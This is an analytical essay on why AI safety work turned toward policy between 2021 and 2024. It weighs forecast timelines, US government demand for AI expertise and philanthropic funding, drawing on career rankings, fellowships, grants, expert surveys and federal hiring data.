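# Career advice, policy fellowships and job postings as evidence of AI safety's turn to policy

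## What is the policy turn, and what evidence could explain it?

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially the catastrophic harm that many of its members fear from systems far more capable than today's. It has two main branches. Technical safety research tries to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, while AI governance works on the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use those systems. The policy turn was a shift in the field's effort between about 2021 and 2024, when a growing share went into government, regulation and policy research instead of technical work.

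Three public records provide evidence of AI safety's turn to policy. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours publishes a ranking of the careers it thinks do the most good. Several US programmes place technical experts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for a fixed term, and an outside funder usually pays. Job boards list vacancies in AI governance. All three show policy work growing, but growth alone is not enough to identify the cause. People in the field may have come to expect advanced AI sooner, governments may have begun to want expertise, or funders may have gained the means to pay for policy programmes.

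### The field and its institutions

*Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser's 2020 account of the grants he oversaw, defines AI governance broadly, to include norms, politics and company processes as well as laws. A career review by 80,000 Hours divides the work into six kinds: jobs in government, policy research, work inside AI companies, advocacy and lobbying, third-party auditing, and international coordination. Some of this work overlaps with technical research. For example, an auditor who tests a model for dangerous abilities needs a technical researcher's skills, but the test may exist to enforce a rule. Any count of "policy" work therefore depends on whether it includes such people.

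80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches and advises on high-impact careers and runs a job board. It has ranked catastrophic risk from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. So when it moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career ranking in August 2024, it changed its view of how best to work on a problem it already ranked first.

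The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period was Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and by the time of the renaming it had helped them give away more than $4 billion across all causes. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. It set up one of the policy fellowships, and Muehlhauser listed advice on AI policy careers among the things it supported and praised 80,000 Hours' career guides and job listings. Because of these ties, if the career ranking and the fellowships point the same way, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected sources would be.

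In this field, "timelines" means beliefs about when AI will be able to do most of what human workers do. Forecasters usually express them as a median year, by which they think arrival is as likely as not, but other measures are also used and are easy to confuse. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2036 at no less than 10 per cent, where transformative means having an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. They also cite a median of June 2033 for artificial general intelligence from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. These two figures don't measure a shift in timelines, because the first is a minimum probability for a scale of impact and the second is a median date for a level of ability. Showing that timelines shortened would require asking comparable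 people the same question at different dates.

### Level and share

A turn to policy requires policy's share of the field to grow. The number of policy jobs, grants or fellows can rise without a turn, because a field that doubles in size will have more people in policy even if nobody's priorities change. This distinction matters because almost every data series from these years goes up. For instance, 80,000 Hours posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, but those totals cover every kind of AI risk work, so they cannot show whether policy's share grew.

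Headcounts are more direct evidence of a turn. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 100 on everything else, including policy, governance and advocacy. For 2025 it estimates 600 and 500. By these figures, the technical workforce doubled while the non-technical workforce grew fivefold. The non-technical share rose from 25 to 45 per cent, which looks like a large turn.

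The estimate is fragile, though. Its compiler judged each organisation's size from team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and called the result an intuitive guess. The 2025 figures also come from a different, longer list of organisations than the 2022 figures. The post gives average growth rates of about 21 per cent a year for technical staff and 30 per cent for non-technical staff. Applying those rates backwards from 2025 gives roughly 340 technical and 230 non-technical staff in 2022, a non-technical share of 40 per cent. The share still rises, but by about five points instead of twenty. These are long-run averages, and the post describes non-technical work speeding up around 2023, so the true change could well lie between the two. One commenter read the same charts as showing governance growing more slowly than technical work.

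Grant figures have a similar weakness. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset also posted on LessWrong, lists governance grants of $3.6 million for 2021. The figure rose to $10.3 million the next year and reached $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. Governance grants thus rose fivefold in dollars over two years, but the size of the rise depends on the starting year. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. That one grant exceeds all the governance money the dataset lists for 2020 to 2023. Spread evenly over its term, it comes to $11 million a year, three times the listed total for 2021. Some of the apparent surge after 2021 may only reflect counting each grant in the year it was awarded.

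Policy's share can also rise without anyone deciding to favour it, if technical grants stall because there are too few people to evaluate them. In October 2023 Cotra, in *New roles on my team*, estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022 and a similar sum so far in 2023. She thought the total could easily double with more staff to assess proposals. Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at the same funder, later agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited this funding, but added that his team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. The clearest evidence of a turn in the full sense is an organisation that gives up technical work for policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest technical groups in the field, switched to communications and policy in 2024.

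### Three explanations

Shorter timelines could explain the turn by making policy work seem more urgent. In 2020 Muehlhauser thought it understandable that few governance specialists worked on transformative AI, because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most actors' planning horizons and might be intractable until later. If people expect transformative AI within ten years, it falls within the planning horizon of a ministry or a career. There is also less time for technical research to mature, which makes rules that slow or constrain development look more valuable. But short timelines could also discourage policy work. The standard government career that 80,000 Hours describes begins at a low level and takes years of promotion, so someone who expects transformative AI in five years might reasonably decide that it is too late to start. A rise in policy work after forecasts shortened would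 therefore be consistent with the timelines explanation but would not establish it, and much of the evidence has to come from the reasons people gave at the time.

The demand explanation is that governments came to want people who understood AI, and the field responded. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2023) reported that governments and companies felt pressure to act, were unsure what to do, and struggled to hire or train the experts they needed. GovAI trains and supplies such experts, so it had an interest in describing a shortage. Better evidence would show that a public body spent money or effort to get this expertise, such as a post that a legislature authorised, a vacancy that an agency filled, or a congressional office's request for a fellow. Berger and Oehlsen observe that since ChatGPT, governments, especially those of the US and China, have begun to prioritise competitiveness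 in AI and access to semiconductors. An agency that hires for those purposes adds to the demand for AI expertise but may have no interest in catastrophic risk.

The supply explanation is that policy programmes grew because philanthropists had the money, grantmakers and candidates to run them, regardless of what governments had asked for. This explanation has to treat money and staff separately, because at Open Philanthropy they moved in opposite directions. Berger (2024), its chief executive, reports in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that its available assets fell by about half during 2022 and later recovered about half of the loss. It paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and lifted the pause early in 2023. Over the same two years, its staff more than doubled, to about 110. Berger describes the 2023 expansion in catastrophic risk work as "more about staffing than funding".

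Staffing had been especially difficult in governance. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, the head of AI governance grantmaking said he had hesitated to hire for some years because the team's strategy kept changing. He called this a mistake and wished he had started growing the team by 2021 at the latest. By 2022 he had far more work than he could handle and began to recruit. His account of the timing supports the supply explanation, because it presents hiring as the constraint. But he does not say where all the work came from, and rising demand would also have brought a funder many more opportunities.

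The explanations differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | Order in time | Stated reasons | Who pays | If timelines shorten while government demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter timelines | Policy work grows after forecasts shorten, even if no government has asked | Little time is left | No firm prediction | Policy work keeps growing |
| Government demand | Growth follows hearings, new laws and authorised posts | Officials want advice; posts stand open | Public budgets, at least in part | Policy work shrinks or moves to other governments |
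| Funder supply | Growth follows a funder's gains in money or staff | Grants, grantmakers and candidates are available | Philanthropic funders | Policy work tracks the funder's budget and staff |

The column on payment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a congressional office can badly want an expert and have no salary to offer. A philanthropist's money then meets a real need. The last column offers the sharpest contrast, but using it requires a period when forecasts and official interest moved in different directions. From 2021 to 2024 they mostly moved together. Early 2025 is more useful because the new US administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI in January and began looking for federal jobs to cut in February, while AI systems kept improving.

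### Why ChatGPT makes the causes hard to separate

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It gave millions of people direct experience of a capable language model, and within months it had affected both forecasts and politics. A chronology on The Republic of Agora (2024) shows how quickly Washington reacted. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before Congress. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. On 21 June the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced a framework for AI legislation. Someone who moved into policy that summer could have been responding to forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner, to Congress's new interest in AI, or to both, and might not have been able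 to say which.

Funding shifted at almost the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending the FTX Future Fund, which had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risk. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and that its disappearance left stronger projects for others to fund. His review cites all three explanations for a single decision to favour work on catastrophic risks: the gap that FTX left, the "raft of legislation" and new government AI safety institutes, and his own raised expectations of AI after its rapid advances. He adds that some of his colleagues were less surprised by these breakthroughs because they had already thought them likely. For them, ChatGPT changed the politics more than it changed their forecasts, so individual testimony may sometimes distinguish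 between explanations when aggregate counts can't.

The causes also affect one another. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, and a member of Open Philanthropy's governance team recalled in its question-and-answer session that colleagues had spent time finding extra signatories for the extinction statement. Berger credits the funder's years of field-building with helping policymakers act sooner. A funder has reason to claim such influence, but if he is even partly right, the funder's work produced some of the government demand of 2023.

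Evidence from before ChatGPT partly avoids this difficulty. Open Philanthropy announced its Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021, and governance grants in the *Genealogy* dataset nearly tripled between 2021 and 2022, though ChatGPT did not appear until eleven months into 2022. ChatGPT therefore cannot explain all of the policy turn. These early dates are also evidence against any demand explanation that begins with the hearings of 2023, but governments may have wanted AI expertise before then. The dates do not show whether timelines or funding better explains the turn.

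### How long each record takes to react

A career ranking can change in a week, since its writers need only agree and rewrite a page. They may also leave it unchanged long after their views have shifted, so the date of a change is the latest date by which their opinion had shifted. A job listing takes longer because an employer must secure a budget and approve a post before advertising it, and 80,000 Hours must then find the advertisement and judge it worth listing. Funders face delays too. Open Philanthropy (2023) wrote that September that its catastrophic risk teams were turning down promising opportunities for lack of time. Applications for the new jobs closed on 27 November, so the people it hired could hardly have affected grants before 2024.

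Fellowships are the slowest to react to events. Applications for the first Technology Policy Fellowship closed on 15 September 2021. Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended about $2.87 million for the programme in January 2022, to pay fellows, some of their host organisations and other costs. The 15 fellows, who worked on either AI or biosecurity, started their placements that summer, most of a year after applying. On the same schedule, fellows starting in summer 2023 would have applied before ChatGPT was released, and the 2024 cohort would be the first whose applicants could have been reacting to it. Host offices could have reacted sooner. They take on fellows after the funder has chosen them, so an office could have wanted a 2023 fellow because of ChatGPT even though the fellow had applied before its release.

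## When did forecasts of advanced AI get shorter?

Forecasts of advanced AI got shorter at different times. Open Philanthropy's best-known forecaster brought her median forecast forward by ten years between 2020 and August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. AI researchers in general hardly changed their forecasts in those years, then brought them forward by about twelve years in 2023. Whether shorter timelines can explain the policy turn therefore depends on whose timelines one means and whether the forecasters were answering the same question each time.

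### Forecasts inside Open Philanthropy

The forecast most closely linked to policy funding came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked her in 2020 to report on when human-level AI would arrive, and her 169-page report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explains in *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on his blog Cold Takes, that it produced several such reports, including Cotra's, to inform its grantmaking.

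In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. To forecast when it would arrive, she started from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. She used these to set the size of an AI model, then used known scaling relationships to estimate how much data it would take to train. The forecast date depends on when developers could afford the computing power for that training.

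Cotra did most of the work on her report between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted a draft that September. It gave about a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were "very much in flux", and Astral Codex Ten gives the median as 2052, so a difference of a few years between two citations means little. The report did not clearly mark a move to shorter timelines at Open Philanthropy. In 2016 the funder had already put the chance by 2036 at no less than 10 per cent, which is compatible with an estimate of 15 per cent.

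The clear change came in August 2022, when Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* reported that her timelines had become considerably shorter. She now gave transformative AI about a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 (up from 15) and 60 per cent by 2050 (up from 50), with a median of 2040. By 3 August, Stein-Perlman (2022) was recommending the update to other readers in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra had revised her forecast more for 2036 than for 2050, and a grant or career that began in 2022 would have much of its effect in those nearer years.

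Much of the revision came from rethinking what transformative AI required. In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because such systems would speed up the development of better ones. She listed this change first among her reasons and described it as a lower bar, so her ten-year shift partly reflects an easier milestone.

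She also said that her views had changed gradually and that no sharp change had prompted the post. She may therefore have held something close to her August 2022 timelines a year before she announced them. She noted that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and in parts of the machine-learning community over the same two years. This fits Berger's recollection that ChatGPT surprised some of his colleagues less than it surprised him.

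Forecasts on Metaculus also moved earlier during 2022. Participants can revise their predictions at any time, so the medians can change within days. One question concerns "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a set of tests in conversation, language, mathematics and video-game play. This is much easier to achieve than transforming the economy, so the forecast dates should be earlier than Cotra's even if everyone agrees about the pace of progress. Most of the year's forecasts predate ChatGPT, which came out with only a month of 2022 left, but a fall measured over the whole year could include a drop in December. Cotra's update is firmer evidence that forecasts were getting shorter before ChatGPT, because it was published before ChatGPT came out.

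### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) is one of four surveys in which the research group has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone adopts it. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and each gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

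In the 2016 survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061, 45 years away. The second survey, which AI Impacts ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, drew 738 responses and gave a date of 2059, 37 years away. AI Impacts ran the third in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Of the 2,778 researchers who took part, 1,714 answered the question about high-level machine intelligence. Grace, Stewart and colleagues calculated a date of 2047 from their answers, 24 years away (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The fourth survey, in December 2024, gave 2042, 18 years away, according to a Hungarian news article on the results (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

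The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, with eight of those years lost before ChatGPT and 19 after it. Some of that fall reflects only the passage of time. If researchers had kept forecasting 2061, their expected wait would still have fallen by six years between 2016 and 2022. The forecast date is therefore a better measure of changed opinion. It moved up by 19 years, two of them before ChatGPT and 17 after, so nearly nine-tenths of the change followed ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues later recalculated the 2022 forecast as 2060, after small changes to their code and data cleaning, which would leave only one year of change before ChatGPT.

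Another survey also found little movement in the earlier years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked machine-learning researchers when machines would collectively be able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks. The resulting date was 2060, compared with the 2058 that the paper cites for 2016. Among people recontacted from the 2016 survey, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. AI Impacts cautions that the changed wording makes much of this data hard to compare with its own. Still, neither survey shows the wider research community shortening its forecasts by much before ChatGPT.

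The drop in 2023 looks like a real change of opinion. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers. The form of the question mattered much more. Answers implied a wait of 34 years when people gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 when they gave years for fixed probabilities. Even 34 is less than the combined figure of 37 from 2022, so the form of the question can't explain the whole drop.

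The exact dates deserve less trust than their direction. Researchers asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, gave 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024. The two events seem nearly identical, yet the dates in the latest survey are 56 years apart, and the people who ran the surveys cannot fully explain why. The results also depend on who is surveyed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. The December 2024 survey may have the opposite bias. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited responded, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey think it underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues it sampled.

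The researchers' near-term forecasts changed much less than their 50 per cent date. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which they saw a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2029 to 2027. The expected dates for 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later. Cotra's 15 per cent date had moved six years, from 2036 to 2030. For a funder worried mainly about an early arrival, her update would have been a stronger reason to change plans than the larger shift in the researchers' 50 per cent date.

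### Disagreement in 2025 and 2026

After 2024, even forecasters who expected advanced AI soon changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then speeds up its own development. The *AI Futures Model*, which the group released in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from the group's new assumption that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo's own forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

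By April 2026 the group's dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. It defines the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The main evidence came from METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Kokotajlo now thought that this length was doubling every four months, rather than every 5.5 as he had previously assumed. As with Cotra in 2022, part of the shift also came from a lower requirement, because Kokotajlo reduced the task length he thought an automated coder would have to manage from three years of work to one.

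In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. The group made a larger revision on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if developers did not deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given a 50 per cent chance of its arriving before 2029. They were reacting to METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

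Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was later in July 2026 than in August 2025, even though the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in April 2026. The two sources conflict only partly, because the AI Futures Project had moved its own dates later in December 2025. They also forecast different events, since a system could transform software engineering at an AI company without passing every test on Metaculus's list. Still, it isn't safe to assume that timelines kept getting shorter throughout 2025 and 2026, when US government policy also changed direction. A fellowship or job posting from those years has to be compared with a particular forecast from a particular month.

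### Which changes came before ChatGPT

Each row below gives the period over which a forecast changed and when the later figure became public. The dates refer to different events, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Period | Forecaster | Event | Change in 50 per cent date | Later figure public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to August 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 to 2040 | August 2022 |
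| 2016 to summer 2022 | AI Impacts respondents | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 to 2059 | August 2022 |
| During 2022 | Metaculus | General AI | Earlier | Continuously |
| Summer 2022 to October 2023 | Grace and colleagues' respondents | High-level machine intelligence | 2059 to 2047 | January 2024 |
| October 2023 to December 2024 | AI Impacts respondents, from Portfolio | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 to 2042 | September 2026 |
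| April to December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Full automation of coding | About 3–5 years later | December 2025 |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Later | Continuously |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo, from Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| August to November 2026 | Kokotajlo, from Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Before 2029 to 2027 | November 2026 |

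Cotra's revision is the most useful for telling the explanations apart. It was substantial, and it came from inside the organisation that paid for much of the policy work. It also came before ChatGPT and the government interest that followed, so it cannot have been a response to either. If shorter timelines drove the policy turn, their effect should appear first in Open Philanthropy's decisions from 2021 and 2022.

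The 2023 shift in researchers' forecasts can't show whether shorter forecasts led to the turn to policy, because Grace and colleagues surveyed the researchers after ChatGPT had begun to affect both forecasts and politics. The results also appeared too late to influence many of the decisions in question. The 2047 figure came out in January 2024, seven months before 80,000 Hours moved AI governance to the top of its ranking. The 2042 figure did not come out until September 2026, although people in the field could have reached similar views without it.

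Even Cotra's revision was published about a year after Open Philanthropy announced its Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021, when her only published median was still about 2050. Her gradual change of mind might already have influenced colleagues. But Open Philanthropy may not have needed shorter timelines, since a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 could have been reason enough to start training people for government.

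## When did the US government start asking for AI expertise?

US officials were asking for AI expertise well before ChatGPT. In March 2021, a commission created by Congress reported that a shortage of skilled people was the government's most obvious weakness in AI. Open Philanthropy announced its Technology Policy Fellowship the same year. Agencies did not begin a coordinated hiring drive until President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023, and most of the specialists they recruited were gone by April 2025. Whether government demand came early enough to explain the policy turn therefore depends on whether demand means a stated need for expertise or a coordinated effort to hire.

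### Four measures of demand

A stated need is an official body's declaration that it lacks expertise. Such declarations take almost no effort, and the people who make them often have no power to hire. Political attention means hearings, speeches and bills. It can also rise without creating any jobs, since a senator can hold a hearing on AI with existing staff.

An authorised post is one for which somebody has found the legal power and the money to hire. Job advertisements give a rough count of these posts, although one advertisement can cover many posts and some vacancies stay empty. Filled posts represent people at work, but counting them also takes care because agencies often announce a hire months before the new employee starts.

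### Before ChatGPT

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the 2019 defence authorisation act, according to Federal News Network. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its testimony shows that it was already raising the shortage of talent with Congress while the fiscal 2021 defence bill was pending.

NSCAI's final report, in March 2021, was blunter. The chapter *Technical Talent in Government* describes an "alarming talent deficit" in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and calls it the greatest obstacle to being ready for AI by 2025. In the *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, the commission's leaders called the shortage of people the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on 12 March, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final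 Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Federal News Network reported that several commissioners told the members that recruiting and keeping AI talent was the most urgent need of all.

The commission's main remedy was a Digital Service Academy, modelled on the military academies, to train civilian technologists. According to Federal News Network's report on the original proposal, students would take a four-year degree, go through security clearance while they studied, and then have to work for the government for five years, starting at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale. Even if Congress had opened the academy at once, its first graduates would not have started work before 2025. The commission also proposed a reserve corps, modelled on the National Guard, to bring in experts from private companies.

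The commission focused on national security and competition with China, so its report is weak evidence that officials wanted advice on catastrophic risk. But it does show that the government wanted AI expertise before ChatGPT was released, so government demand could help explain AI safety's turn to policy even before then.

Congress had also begun to legislate on the federal AI workforce. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to identify the skills AI staff need. OPM (2024) lists surveys, focus groups and a competency model as its work under that law. These are preparations for hiring, and they were still under way after ChatGPT came out. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 probably had a quicker effect. It required agencies to make more use of data, and federal advertisements for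 technical staff of all kinds then spiked in 2020.

That spike appears in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study that includes a count of federal job listings. Agencies posted no technical vacancies that explicitly mentioned AI in 2016, 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024. About 1,100 of the roughly 1,600 AI listings since 2016 date from before 2024, when the effects of Biden's order would have begun to show. The count covers only federal vacancies, whereas the 80,000 Hours job board also lists posts at bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. By this measure, agencies were looking for AI staff before ChatGPT, but on a small scale. AI listings made up just under 3 per cent of the 56,000 technical vacancies the government advertised over the whole period.

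### Attention in 2023, then an order to hire

Political attention rose fastest in 2023. The 2021 hearing was held by subcommittees on defence technology and national security. Two years later, Altman's testimony in May and Schumer's framework in June brought AI to the Senate's leadership. That autumn Schumer hosted the AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from company heads, researchers and other experts in closed meetings. By October AI had become one of the most popular topics on Capitol Hill, as Matsakis reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023).

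The AI safety field was seeking this attention. Matsakis found several new think tanks working in Washington, most of them linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supplied much of the field's money and staff. One, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had launched in August and said it had already met two dozen lawmakers. The Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

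Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told federal agencies to hire people with AI expertise. It launched a "National AI Talent Surge" and created an AI and Tech Talent Task Force, convened by the White House, to run it. In December, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave agencies direct-hire authority for AI jobs, which let them skip the usual scoring and ranking of candidates. OPM also let them make temporary appointments of up to four years to carry out the order.

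The task force reported to the president in April 2024. AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) gives these figures for AI specialists and for "AI-enabling" staff, a category that extends to lawyers, product managers and recruiters:

| Route into government | Rise in AI applicants | Hires, 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | Planned hires, April to August 2024 |
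|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service (senior technologists, based in the White House) | 2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows (senior advisers, one year) | 604% | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps (early-career, two years) | 176% | 0 | 52 |
| Direct hiring by agencies | About 200% | More than 150 | Not given |
| Total | About 288% | More than 172 | More than 72 |

The Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles within two weeks of the order. The Digital Service received applications from 507 people with AI-related skills and had hired one of them by the end of March. Any gap that philanthropists filled was therefore not a shortage of people willing to apply for technical jobs in government.

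Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire more than 500 additional AI staff by September 2025 and reported that they would need over 350 beyond that. The gap between stated need and planned posts is rarely quantified. The Defense Department planned for over 9,000 AI and AI-enabling staff by fiscal 2025, but the task force did not say how many the department had hired.

The number of filled posts rose more slowly after the first five months. It passed 200 by 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), and 250 by the order's first anniversary, according to its *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Both figures are minimums, so the pace is approximate. The task force's table implies 244 filled posts by the end of August if every planned hire arrived. The reported totals are close to that, which suggests that agencies made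 few further direct hires after March.

Many of these hires had little to do with AI governance. The task force said the surge was meant to help the government use AI in public services, build the capacity to regulate it, and oversee government research. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, one of the surge's best-known results, aimed to recruit 50 technologists to work on air travel, border security, child exploitation and cyber defence, and had recruited just over 30 by October 2024. Other recruits did write policy, though often for the government's own use of AI. The surge is good evidence that the government wanted people who understood AI, but much weaker evidence that it wanted AI safety specialists.

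### Why stated need did not quickly become jobs

More than two and a half years passed between the commission's report and Biden's order, partly because of money. A president can order agencies to hire, but only Congress can appropriate the funds. The task force's requests to Congress included $20 million for AI and tech talent at the US Digital Service, $8 million for digital teams at eleven agencies and $5 million for a government-wide recruiting effort at OPM. It also wanted Congress to lift a legal cap on the fund that supports the Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps, so that both programs could grow with demand from agencies.

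Federal budgeting adds further delay because, according to Brookings, the process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers. An agency that realised in spring 2023 that it needed AI staff would therefore have had to wait until October 2024 at the earliest for money to hire them, unless it could move funds from something else.

Low pay and slow, confusing recruitment made the posts hard to fill. The task force accepted that the government could not match private salaries for technical roles, and OPM sent Congress a proposal to raise several limits on special pay for technical staff. One recruiter told Government Executive (2024) that many people wanted to work in government but could not understand the job descriptions or gave up during the long hiring process. Direct-hire authority was meant to speed up hiring, but agencies used it for only about 30 per cent of their AI advertisements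 in the surge's first months.

Security clearances lengthen the wait for jobs in defence, intelligence and some other national security offices. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, they can take many months, and past drug use can complicate an application. The agencies whose shortage the commission called alarming were the ones most likely to require a clearance.

A member of the House pays staff from a fixed annual allowance and may employ no more than 18 permanent staff, who handle scheduling, the press and constituents' problems as well as policy. An office that hires an AI specialist usually has to do without somebody else. Committee staff can specialise more and do more of the bill drafting, but those jobs are harder to get. These limits help explain why an office that wanted advice on AI in 2023 might have turned to a fellow paid by a philanthropy.

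### Borrowing staff from outside

Agencies can also borrow experts from universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments for a limited time under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The lender usually keeps the person on its payroll, and the agency may reimburse some or all of the cost. Because a loan doesn't require a new permanent post, it can meet a need that never appears in job listings. In 2024 the task force described these loans as excellent but "underutilized" and suggested that the president encourage institutions to make and fund more of them.

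One staff loan from before ChatGPT shows why such arrangements are hard to interpret. Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, where he used the act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a colleague from the centre, to work on AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly, according to documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The centre had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding.

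The reimbursement suggests that the government really wanted AI expertise before ChatGPT existed, since the White House spent public money on Buchanan's. But the official who asked for him had been the founding director of the think tank that supplied him, so the request and the funder-backed expert came from the same small network.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, was harsher, arguing in 2024 letters to federal agencies that AI staff on such loans might be shaping policy to suit their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledges that a tie to the centre does not show that donors dictated anyone's views. For dating the government's demand for AI expertise, who paid the staff matters more than Cruz's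 objection, because an outside institution may be listed as the employer even when the government is paying.

### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order soon after returning to office in January 2025. A month later, reports of planned cuts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent of the US AI Safety Institute, alarmed safety advocates (Meyer, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, 2025). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged that the administration's plan to dismiss 497 staff jeopardized the talent surge.

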